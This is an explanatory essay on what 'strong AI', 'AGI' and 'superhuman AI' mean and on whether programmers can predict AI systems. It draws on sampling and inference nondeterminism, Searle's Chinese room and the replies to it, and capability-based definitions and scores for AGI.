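# Strong AI, AGI and superhuman AI: what the terms mean, and whether programmers can predict such systems

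## How programs and trained networks come to act, and what predicting them means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do tasks that otherwise take human thought, such as playing chess, translating a letter or planning a journey. Public debate about its future uses three terms, often interchangeably. *Strong AI*, in the philosopher John Searle's sense, is the thesis that a suitably programmed computer has a mind. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means a system with roughly human breadth of cognitive ability. *Superhuman AI* means a system better than the best humans at a stated task or range of tasks, which may be as narrow as chess.

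An old claim holds that the more advanced kinds of AI must be unpredictable to their programmers. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents a modern version of this claim, with an epigraph from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that learning machines may "develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". Whether the claim holds depends on how such machines come to act and on what exactly we are trying to predict.

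### Typed rules and trained weights

Most software consists of instructions that a person wrote. A simple electronic thermostat may have just two, one that switches the heating on below 19 degrees and one that switches it off above 21. Anyone who reads them can predict what the thermostat will do at 18 degrees and, if it does something else, can look for the faulty line or broken sensor. Large programs are much harder to follow, and programmers often misjudge their own code, but somebody still wrote each rule.

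Chatbots and other recent general-purpose systems are built differently. Engineers write code that defines a *neural network*, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units, and a procedure for adjusting the connections between the units. Each connection has a strength, a number called a *weight*, and the weights together determine how the network responds to any input. Large networks have millions of weights, and some may have trillions. Engineers don't set them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the technology and its dangers, explains that a training algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong, so that performance improves. In an image network, the first layers may come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers to faces or whole objects, without engineers writing rules for recognizing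 them.

Developers train a language model in two stages. In *pre-training*, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and its weights are adjusted until it is good at predicting how a text continues. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Post-training* then makes the network usable. Developers train it further on chosen examples, and then by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a checking procedure finds correct, and penalises poor ones. They alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them. Developers choose the examples, rewards and tests, but they largely have to find out afterwards what rules the network has learned, by testing it or trying to read its weights.

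### From scores to words, and from words to actions

A language model produces a reply in small pieces called *tokens*, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial for managers and researchers, set out the steps. The network takes in the *context*, meaning all the text so far: the operator's instructions, the user's question and whatever part of the reply already exists. It computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

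p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / [exp(z(1)/T) + … + exp(z(K)/T)]

Here z(i) is the score of candidate i, K is the size of the vocabulary and T is a setting called the *temperature*. Separate software, called the decoder, then picks one token and adds it to the context, and the calculation repeats for the next token.

In the tutorial's toy example, a customer has asked about a refund and the vocabulary has only four entries: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0). At temperature 1, their probabilities are 63.7, 20.2, 14.2 and 1.9 per cent. A *greedy* decoder always takes the top candidate. A *sampling* decoder uses a random number between 0 and 1 to choose a candidate according to these probabilities, so over many runs it looks up the order about 64 times in 100. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the top candidate's probability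 to 86.9 per cent, and raising it to 2 lowers that probability to 45.3 per cent. Developers accept the variation partly because greedy decoding can produce repetitive text.

Each token becomes part of the context for the next, so sampling one different token can change the rest of the reply. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible sequences of twenty tokens.

On its own, the model only produces text. It becomes an *agent* when developers surround it with software, often called scaffolding, that treats some of the text as commands. If the model writes a request to search the web, run a piece of code or issue a credit, the scaffolding carries it out, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, repeating this until the task ends. Small differences in wording then become differences in what the agent does. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal, a database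 query in one run selects customers whose status is "active", while in another run it selects those whose status is "active" or "pending". The agent's surroundings also change between runs, including web pages, stock levels, the time and other people.

### Five things to predict

Suppose a shop is about to let such an agent handle refunds. The manager may want to know which tool the agent will call next. This is *exact-action prediction*, which means predicting the specific move, sentence or step a system will produce. She may only want to know whether the agent will settle the dispute, regardless of the steps it takes (*outcome prediction*). She may ask how many refunds in a thousand will go to people who aren't entitled to them (*rate prediction*), or whether next year's model will be able to handle Portuguese (*capability prediction*). Or she may want a *guarantee*, a proof that the agent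 will never pay out more than the purchase price.

| | Thermostat | Chess engine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact action | At 18 degrees the heating comes on | The next move; in general this takes the same search | The next sentence; in general this takes the same model and input |
| Outcome | The room stays near 20 degrees | The engine beats a club player | The customer learns the right refund policy |
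| Rate | Switches per winter day | Share of games won against a rival engine | False statements per thousand replies |
| Capability | Holds a temperature, nothing else | Plays at master strength, and only chess | Which languages or exams the next version will manage |
| Guarantee | Heating never stays on above 21 degrees, if sensor and switch work | No illegal moves: feasible to prove. No losses: no proof | No dangerous advice: no known proof |

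Success at the kind of prediction in one row does not guarantee success in the others. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict precisely and consistently the specific actions of an intelligent system, even when one knows its goals, which corresponds to the top row. He allows that people can still make statistical predictions that are better than chance, and that they can often predict the result without knowing the steps. For example, the makers of the chess computer Deep Blue could expect it to play to win without knowing its moves. So a person can accept his claims about exact actions and still expect to predict outcomes and rates fairly well.

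He also concludes that unpredictability rules out AI that is 100 per cent safe. The failure of exact-action prediction is not enough to show this, because some guarantees don't depend on such prediction. If every payment in the shop must pass through a few lines of ordinary code that reject any sum above the purchase price, the manager can be sure that no payment will exceed that price, even though nobody can say what the model will write. But such a limit works for a property that a programmer can state exactly, and safety includes a great many properties that nobody has managed to state.

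Predicting a system's exact actions may also be undesirable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes AI prediction as a separate research field, points out that people use generative systems to get outputs they could not have produced themselves. It recommends forecasting whether the result will be correct or safe rather than the system's full behaviour.

### Who predicts, and with what

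The same work describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that each succeed, on average, 62.5 per cent of the time. System A fails on winding roads and system B fails in fog. Whether C and D succeed depends on both conditions together, and neither condition predicts when E and F will fail. A passenger who knows the road ahead can predict fairly well whether A will get her there, but for E she has only the average success rate to go on.

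Predictability therefore depends on the predictor as well as on the system. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* builds this into its definition. Take all the forecasting methods available within some budget b of data, computing power and so on, and call that family F(b). The unpredictability of a system is the error of the best of them:

Q = min over f in F(b) of the expected penalty S(f, v)

Here v is what happens and S is a penalty for forecasts that miss it. A bigger budget can make the same system more predictable, but chance limits how accurate any forecast can be. For a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the best possible forecast is 0.7, and its average squared error is 0.21 however much anyone studies the coin. Theorists call uncertainty *epistemic* if further study could remove it and *aleatory* if it comes from chance that study could not remove. *Perceived System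 Predictability* (2026) applies the same distinction to how predictable a system feels to its users, and adds a facet called effective predictability.

Whether programmers can predict a system thus depends on the system and on the means they use. With pencil and paper, a programmer can work out what a thermostat will do, but computing a single token from a network with a billion weights would take her more than thirty years at one multiplication a second. With a computer and a record of past results, she can fit a statistical forecast, as the passenger in system A might. If she has a copy of the system, she can run the copy first and see what it does.

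Some would say that this last method is cheating, because it replaces prediction with the event itself. The objection rests on *computational irreducibility*, a term from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) explains the idea intuitively: the nth state of some step-by-step processes can be reached only through the n − 1 states before it, so no method can get there faster than the process does. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) finds this definition too strict, since a process should still count as irreducible if the only other route goes through nearly the same steps, though "nearly the same" is hard to define precisely.

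An irreducible computation has no shortcut, but someone can still run a copy of it early. If the copy finishes before the original acts, and received the same inputs, including the random draws and whatever the tools returned, then running it should count as prediction, because its owner knows the result in advance. Switching on the original and watching it is only observation. Holding back a finished reply while a filter checks it falls between prediction and observation. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* classes such checks as "reactive" and considers them easier than forecasting beforehand, but unsuitable for some systems because of cost, safety or privacy.

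These conditions can be met for a chatbot's single reply, but often not for an agent, because a copy cannot issue a real refund to find out how the customer responds. Hydari and Iqbal advise testers to freeze or record the agent's surroundings, which makes the forecast only as good as the recording. Running a copy also tests one input at a time, so it does not show how the system will act on inputs that nobody thought to try.

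Less detailed questions may avoid the difficulty. Yampolskiy cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes become predictable at large scale if the observer ignores the small details.

### Determinism and surprise

A system is *deterministic* if the same inputs always give the same output. A deterministic system can still be hard to predict. A language model that samples its replies can still be deterministic, because computers normally sample with a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic procedure that starts from a number called a seed. Two copies of a model with the same seed, weights, context and arithmetic will produce the same sampled reply. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script that demonstrates this with two copies of the small model GPT-2.

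Commercial services give varying replies even at temperature zero, where the decoder takes the top token every time. In an experiment described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent a large open model the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

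A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, even when it always picks the highest-scoring token, because computers round numbers. Rounding makes the order of additions matter. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab traces the variation to the number of other people's requests that the server handles in the same batch. The batch size alters the order of the additions, which shifts the scores very slightly and can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. The lab rejects the common explanation that the many processors on a chip finish in an unpredictable order, since the same multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time. An operator who sees every request could therefore call the server deterministic, but a user who sees only their own requests could not.

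Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the two leading scores must be for batching to change which token ranks first. They ran a small model over 32,640 token choices, once with each text alone and once in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases (0.19 per cent), and in all of them the two leading scores had been within 0.05 of each other. Repeating the runs with each text alone changed nothing. Even a low rate of change matters in a long answer, because one different token is enough to make two replies differ. When they trained a model to separate its leading scores more widely, the share of answers to school mathematics problems that differed somewhere fell from 53.8 to 38.1 per cent, but accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

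Thinking Machines Lab eliminated this variation by rewriting the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected it, and all 1,000 replies came out the same. In a separate speed test, the method took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reasonably concludes that exact repeatability is a tractable engineering problem, not a fundamental limit. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) observes that the same numerical effects shift the token probabilities from which a decoder samples, so the fix also matters for sampled replies. The variation comes from the servers and affects weak models too, so it is not evidence that advanced machines must be unpredictable.

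A model that gives the same reply every time can still be unpredictable. Nobody could have written out the reply about Feynman, identical in all thousand runs, without first running the model. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) argues more generally that "frozen" systems, which have stopped learning, are also unpredictable. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) attributes the unpredictability to how hard networks are to understand, since mathematics and code specify them completely.

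Nguyen's example is an image classifier that recognises cows on grass much more readily than cows on a beach. Such a system can give the same photograph the same wrong answer every time, because it need not involve any sampling. The network relied on the grass, which usually appeared with cows in the training pictures. Researchers call the change of setting a *distribution shift*, meaning that the conditions of use differ from those in training or testing. An error rate measured in testing is therefore a sound forecast only for use that resembles the tests. According to Nguyen, no method can reliably tell in every case when an input lies outside the range of the training data, so developers may not know that a shift has happened until errors appear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related "evaluation gap", in which systems often do well in tests before release and worse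 in real conditions.

### Explanation and control

Explaining a system means saying why it did something, usually afterwards. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* considers whether anyone could have anticipated a delivery robot's failure to bring a parcel. That is a separate question from whether anyone can explain the failure. The passenger in system A can predict her trip from the shape of the road and may know nothing about the software, while an engineer may be able to explain in detail a crash that she could not have foreseen. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists unpredictability and lack of explanation as distinct problems. The first makes it harder to verify a system before use, and the second makes it harder to diagnose its failures.

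Control is the power to stop a system, reject its decisions and correct its behaviour. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* quotes with approval the view that control requires predictability. That seems too strong for stopping a slow system, since anyone can unplug a chess engine without guessing its next move. The view is much more plausible when the harm is done before a person can react. A manager who hears of a wrong payment after the money has gone could have prevented it only by foreseeing it or setting a limit in advance. Prediction is also possible without control. The manager may know quite accurately that three refunds in a thousand will be wrong, without being able to tell which three.

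## Strong AI: the claim that a program can have a mind

The shop manager can forecast her agent's wrong payments without asking whether it understands what a refund is. Strong AI is a claim about that kind of understanding. Searle (1980) introduced the term in *Minds, brains, and programs*, where he distinguished two views of computer models of human thought. The view he called *weak AI* treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind, which lets researchers state and test their hypotheses more precisely. *Strong AI* is the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states, and that the program also explains how people do.

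Searle had no objection to weak AI. He used both terms to name theses about programs and minds, so it makes little sense to ask whether a given machine "is" strong AI. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) stressed that supporters of strong AI think a computer running the right program must have thoughts, not just that it might. They believe this whether the computer is made of silicon chips or beer cans, because they think running the right program is all there is to thinking. Someone who suspects that a chatbot has a mind because of something special about its chips does not believe in strong AI.

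### The Chinese room

Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. People who hear this will say that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions eating. Schank's program could give similar answers because its programmers had given it an outline of what usually happens in restaurants.

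To test whether such a program understands the story, Searle imagined doing its job himself. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People pass in sheets of Chinese symbols, and an English rule book, which identifies the symbols by shape alone, tells him which ones to pass back. Unknown to him, the sheets contain a story and questions about it, and the symbols he passes back are the answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, though he has done everything a computer does when it runs the program.

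The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning in three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The logic is sound, since a single counterexample defeats a claim about "any system". The dispute is over whether Searle, sitting in the room, is the system that ought to understand.

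Searle later generalized the argument. Programs are formal, meaning they handle symbols by shape alone (*syntax*). Minds have contents, since a thought is about something (*semantics*). Syntax alone is not enough for semantics, so no program alone is enough for a mind. The room is his evidence that syntax is not enough. He added that the man in the room could read the symbols as chess moves while an onlooker read them as stock market predictions, and nothing in the symbols would make either of them wrong.

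The philosopher David Chalmers answered with a parody, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The mistake is to treat a running program as if it were only text. Searle would probably answer that any physical powers a running computer has, such as giving off heat, come from its materials, which strong AI treats as irrelevant. But a program also determines which of the machine's states cause which others, and that pattern of causes is neither a string of symbols nor a property of silicon in particular. The real disagreement is about whether such a pattern could amount to understanding, which the Chinese room argument does not settle.

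Even if the argument succeeds, it does not rule out thinking machines. Searle thought it obvious that machines can think, because brains are machines, and he thought that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think too. He left open whether other materials could produce thought. He also admitted that he had not disproved the claim that programs explain human understanding, only shown that nobody had given a reason to believe it.

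Schank's group wrote its program by hand, but a modern language model gets its weights from training. Searle denied that this kind of difference matters. In place of the room, he imagined a gym full of English speakers, each doing the work of one unit in a neural network, and argued that nobody there would understand Chinese either. One man could also do all the network's calculations himself, though very slowly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett considers speed essential to intelligence, because a creature that thinks too slowly cannot cope with its surroundings. Tim Maudlin disagrees, and he seems right about understanding. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

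### The systems reply and the robot reply

Searle collected objections as he presented the argument at different universities. One he heard at Berkeley, which he called the *systems reply*, holds that the whole system understands Chinese, and that the man is only one component of it, like the processor in a computer, along with the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols and do all the work in his head. No part of the system would then be outside him, and he would still not know which symbol means "hamburger". Searle also argued that if taking in inputs and producing outputs by a program were enough for understanding, as the reply implies, a stomach might understand too, because someone could describe digestion as information processing.

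The memorising answer assumes that if a person does not understand something, no part of him can. Jack Copeland, a philosopher and logician, gives the counterexample that parts of our brains solve the equations that let us catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve them ourselves. The philosopher David Cole suggests asking the room personal questions in Chinese, such as how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers will not describe Searle, so Cole concludes that if anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is someone other than Searle, even when the whole program is running inside Searle's head.

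Copeland and Cole show that Searle's ignorance of Chinese does not prove that nobody in the room understands it, but they don't show that anybody does. The program would produce the same answer about breakfast whether or not anybody there understood Chinese. Each side therefore relies on its view of whether processing symbols can ever amount to understanding their meaning.

Supporters of the *robot reply*, which Searle heard at Yale, concede that a computer shut in a room cannot know what a hamburger is. They propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that it can see hamburgers and pick them up. Searle imagined himself inside the robot. The camera's signals reach him as more symbols, and some of the symbols he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know either fact and still understands nothing.

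Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of computational theories of mind, replied that a man with a rule book is the wrong link between symbols and the world, and that some other link might work, though he admitted that nobody knew what it would be. His objection is fair, but Searle pointed out that if a program needs suitable connections to the world before it can understand anything, then the program alone is not enough. A supporter of the robot reply can therefore agree that strong AI, as Searle defined it, is false and still expect robots to think.

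### How the term came to mean general ability

Searle's 1980 article already addressed an objection that would widen the term. The objection was that engineers would eventually build devices with whatever causes understanding in brains, and that this would be artificial intelligence too. Searle did not dispute the prediction, but he complained that the objection redefined strong AI as whatever artificially produces cognition, so that it was no longer a precise thesis that people could test.

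According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the AI researchers Simon and Eisenstadt distinguished two versions of strong AI in 2002. They conceded that Searle had refuted "logical strong AI", the thesis that a program must understand if it passes the *Turing test*, in which a computer has to pass for a human in typed conversation. They defended "empirical strong AI", the thesis that a computer can be programmed to meet the ordinary criteria for understanding, which researchers could support by examining what actual programs do. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for machine intelligence that matches or exceeds human intelligence. Many writers now treat the term as a synonym for AGI, which they often define by what a system can do.

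Philosophers still use the older sense. *Argumento da Sala Chinesa revisitado* (2025), an article in a Brazilian philosophy journal, revisits Searle's debate about strong AI with ChatGPT as its example. The meaning of "weak AI" has also changed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes it as the view that computers only simulate thought and don't really understand. Searle's original definition was only that computers are useful for studying minds, which a person could accept without having an opinion on whether computers understand anything.

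"Strong AI" can mean a machine with a mind or a machine as capable as a person, and confusing the two can lead to faulty arguments. Searle's argument against strong AI in the first sense doesn't show that no machine will be as capable as a person, because he assumed from the outset that the room answers as well as a native speaker. Conversely, if a company announces a system that can do any office job and newspapers call it strong AI, readers may conclude from the name that it has a mind.

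Philosophers can come close to the same mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Thagard held in 2013 that self-driving cars had refuted the Chinese room argument. But driving is an ability, and Searle never denied that computers could acquire impressive abilities. The cars count against him only if their contact with the road gives their symbols meaning. That claim is the robot reply, and it needs its own defence. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, describes people who accept that language models have passed the test but deny that they are intelligent. That position is consistent, whether or not it is correct. To check an argument about "strong AI", a reader can replace the term with "a program that has a mind" or "a machine that can do what people do" and see whether the argument still works with the same phrase throughout.

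### A mindless worker and a simple mind

Nothing in the theory of computation seems to rule out a system that can do every job people do, from tax law to plumbing, but has no understanding in Searle's sense. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland pointed out in Scientific American (1990) that an ordinary digital computer, given the right program and enough memory and time, can produce any systematic pattern of responses to its surroundings. Searle thought that a machine could have human capacities without any mental states, just as his adding machine could calculate without knowing what a number was.

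People who use "strong AI" to mean general ability would call this worker a successful example of it. In Searle's sense, the same machine would be a counterexample to strong AI, because it would run the right program without having a mind. Its employer might never notice the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if machines used language as well as people in every context, nobody could test for "real" understanding, and such understanding would add nothing to what we use language for. Searle replied to a similar objection that he was asking what understanding is, not how we detect it in others.

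A robot with roughly the mind of a dog would feel things, want things and believe that its owner was at the door, but it could not follow a conversation or fill in a form. If it had these beliefs solely because of its program, Searle would be wrong and the central claim of strong AI would be right, even though the robot fell far short of AGI. If instead artificial neurons gave it those beliefs through their physical and chemical properties, Searle could accept that it had a mind without changing his view.

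Some AI researchers have set a much lower threshold for mental states. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, wrote that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle thought this ruled out strong AI as a science of the mind, because a theory that attributes beliefs to thermostats cannot explain what distinguishes minds from everything else.

### Having a mind and being predictable

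Whether a machine has a mind is a separate question from whether people can predict what it will do. McCarthy and Searle disagreed about whether a thermostat believes that the room is cold, but either could have predicted that it would switch the heating on at 18 degrees. Schank's program could rarely surprise its programmers once they had corrected its errors, because they had built it by hand and it produced only a sentence or two about restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a large language model can write many paragraphs whose content may be new to the people who coded it. If Searle is right, neither program understands a word, so a mindless program can be easy or hard to predict, depending on how people built it and how much it can do.

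Knowing what someone wants can make their behaviour easier to predict. A waiter who brings out a burnt hamburger can expect a complaint because he knows what the customer wanted. Dennett recommends treating machines the same way where it works, for example by predicting a chess computer's moves as if it wanted to win. This method requires only that the machine's behaviour fit the supposed desire, so it can succeed whether or not the machine really wants anything.

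A thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn separates the question of whether a system has a mind from the question of whether anyone can predict its behaviour. Surgeons replace the cells of your brain one by one with chips that respond to every input exactly as the old cells did. If Searle is right about programs, Pylyshyn suggested, you would keep talking as you do now but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. A friend who could guess your order in a restaurant before the operation could guess it equally well afterwards, because the loss of a mind would not change your behaviour.

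If strong AI were true, the right program would be enough for a mind, and programmers could predict that mind's choices by first running a copy under the same conditions, as they can with a chatbot's single reply. The idea that a real mind must be unpredictable because it chooses freely is a separate claim about freedom and is not part of strong AI.

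## AGI defined by what a system can do

Most people who define AGI do so by which tasks a machine can do and how well it does them. They don't address the question Searle raised when he imagined a room that answers in Chinese as well as a native speaker and asked whether anything in it understands the language.

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about military technology. He meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge and can serve wherever industry or an army would otherwise need human intelligence. *Position: Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), credits Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, one of its co-authors, with popularizing the term among computer scientists in 2001. Legg and Goertzel used it for a machine that can do the cognitive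 tasks people can typically do, and dropped the comparison with the brain's complexity.

The new term referred to generality, which chess computers lacked. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not play checkers. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare such programs to animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can learn to do the other's work, while people can learn to do both by watching. Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that human intelligence may not be truly general either, since people are much better at some tasks than at others, and claim only that it applies far more widely than that of other animals. Generality is therefore a matter of degree, and a definition of AGI has to state how much is enough.

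According to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, breadth also makes an AGI's behavior hard to predict, because it will work in many settings that nobody can list beforehand. The designer of a toaster, by contrast, can think through what happens to bread inside it.

### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". As the newspaper Business Standard points out, this means the system must be good at many kinds of work and must do it without a person directing every step.

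Morris and colleagues like that this definition ignores how the system works inside and measures it by economic value. They object that some tasks that take intelligence, such as making art or responding to people's feelings, have no clear price. They also think the wording implies that the system must actually be at work in the economy, so a machine that could do every accountant's job might not count as AGI if the law did not allow it to practise.

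The word "most" is also ambiguous. Suppose office work accounts for 55 per cent of the wages in a country but only 40 per cent of the hours people work. A system that outperforms people at all office work and nothing else would meet the definition if "most" refers to wages, but not if it refers to hours. Automation could also change which work counts as valuable. If machines did bookkeeping almost for free, bookkeepers' wages would collapse, and bookkeeping would no longer be valuable work as measured by wages. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, makes the related objection that the definition rests on a value judgement, because what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.

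OpenAI's phrase "outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans. The system might have to beat the average worker, the best one or a whole firm, and it might have to beat them on quality or only on price. The phrase also doesn't specify how reliable the system must be. A system could draft better contracts than most lawyers 99 days out of 100 but cite a nonexistent statute on the other day.

OpenAI has defined AGI in different ways. *Our vision for the future of AGI* described it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work or autonomy. Fortune (2025) gave OpenAI's public definition as a system that performs most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. That definition excludes physical work such as plumbing, and a system can meet it by matching human performance.

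### A grid of levels

Morris and colleagues replaced the single threshold for AGI with a grid. One axis is performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, which has two values. A *narrow* system handles a clearly limited task or set of tasks, and a *general* one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples below come from the paper and date from September 2023.

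| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None yet |
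| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | The chess program Stockfish | None yet |

The grid places different definitions of AGI at different levels. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI because they could handle so many topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues call such models "Emerging AGI". They think "Competent AGI" fits most older definitions, including Legg's, and that OpenAI's Charter comes closer to "Exceptional AGI". A system could therefore meet Legg's definition and still be two levels short of OpenAI's.

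The middle levels are harder to reach than they look because a system is compared only with people who have the relevant skill. Morris and colleagues compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. By the same rule, its tax advice would be compared with that of tax advisers, and its Portuguese with that of Portuguese speakers. Any one person has only a small share of all these skills, so no human being would reach the Competent level if the list of tasks includes specialists' work, though a great many would if it covers only what nearly everyone learns to do.

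Morris and colleagues do not supply the list or specify what share of it a system must master. They require the stated performance on "most" cognitive tasks in one place, but elsewhere they expect the share to be very high, though probably below 100 per cent. On a list of 1,000 tasks, 501 would satisfy the first description and perhaps 980 the second. They consider the ability to learn new tasks, and to know when to ask for help, a prerequisite for generality, but do not settle whether failing tasks that test these abilities would disqualify a system at every level.

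A few brilliant results cannot raise a general system's rating, whatever share of tasks is eventually required. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated chatbots Emerging overall because they judged them to be at that level for most tasks, though Competent at writing short essays and simple code. A system can, however, fail completely at a minority of tasks and keep its level.

The performance ratings take reliability into account. The image generator DALL-E 2 was rated Expert because it drew better pictures than most people can, but it did not reach the level above because it sometimes drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. Morris and colleagues add that in practice it may have been only Competent for most users, because they did not know how to write good instructions for it.

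The grid treats generality more crudely. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticise it for making generality all or nothing, and propose five levels of generality for AI agents. Their objection seems right, since a system that has mastered three professions should not be in the same column as one that has mastered thirty. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) presents the grid as a first step and finds that proposed tests still miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. It proposes a list of human abilities an AGI should match.

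### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) already contained such a list. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by analysing more than a century of ability tests to see which abilities are correlated. They took ten broad abilities from the theory, made each worth 10 points, and adapted tests designed for people to measure them. Under their definition, a system that earns all 100 points is an AGI.

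| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 earned 7 of the 10 points for reasoning. It got both points for deduction, both for working out what other people know or believe, and the single point for planning. It got two of the four points for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern) and missed the one point for adaptation, which is tested with a card-sorting game. The player hears only "right" or "wrong" after each card and has to infer the sorting rule, then notice when it changes.

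Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. A sample question in this category asks what topic the user discussed with someone the day before. Developers often work around this gap by putting a lot of text into the model's context, such as all the code for a project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" because one ability hides the lack of another. They argue that it is expensive and breaks down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

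A system scores 100 only if it earns full marks in all ten abilities. Below 100, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, so a system could score 90 with no long-term memory at all. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten results along with the total. If the score were the lowest of the ten results instead of their sum, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero, and the score would not show the progress between them.

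Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice. If storing memories counted for 20 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80 equally, GPT-5 would score about 51. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20 points each and the other seven shared 40 equally, it would score 74. This 23-point gap comes entirely from the weights, so a claim that a system is "57 per cent of the way to AGI" means little. There is also no reason to think that the remaining points are as easy to gain as the earlier ones.

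Reliability is worth four points, which a system earns by not making things up when it recalls facts. GPT-5 earned none. A system could therefore score 96 while frequently inventing facts, though it would not yet count as an AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues use a single well-educated adult as the standard, which avoids the problem with specialists' skills because it excludes knowledge that people have only collectively. The standard is still demanding. One sample question asks for the value of k that makes the integral of kxe^(−2x) from zero to infinity equal to 1. The answer is 4, and many people with degrees could not find it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 points represent mastery of everything tested, which is more than a college education. The sample questions are in English and reflect particular cultures, and the tests leave out physical skills.

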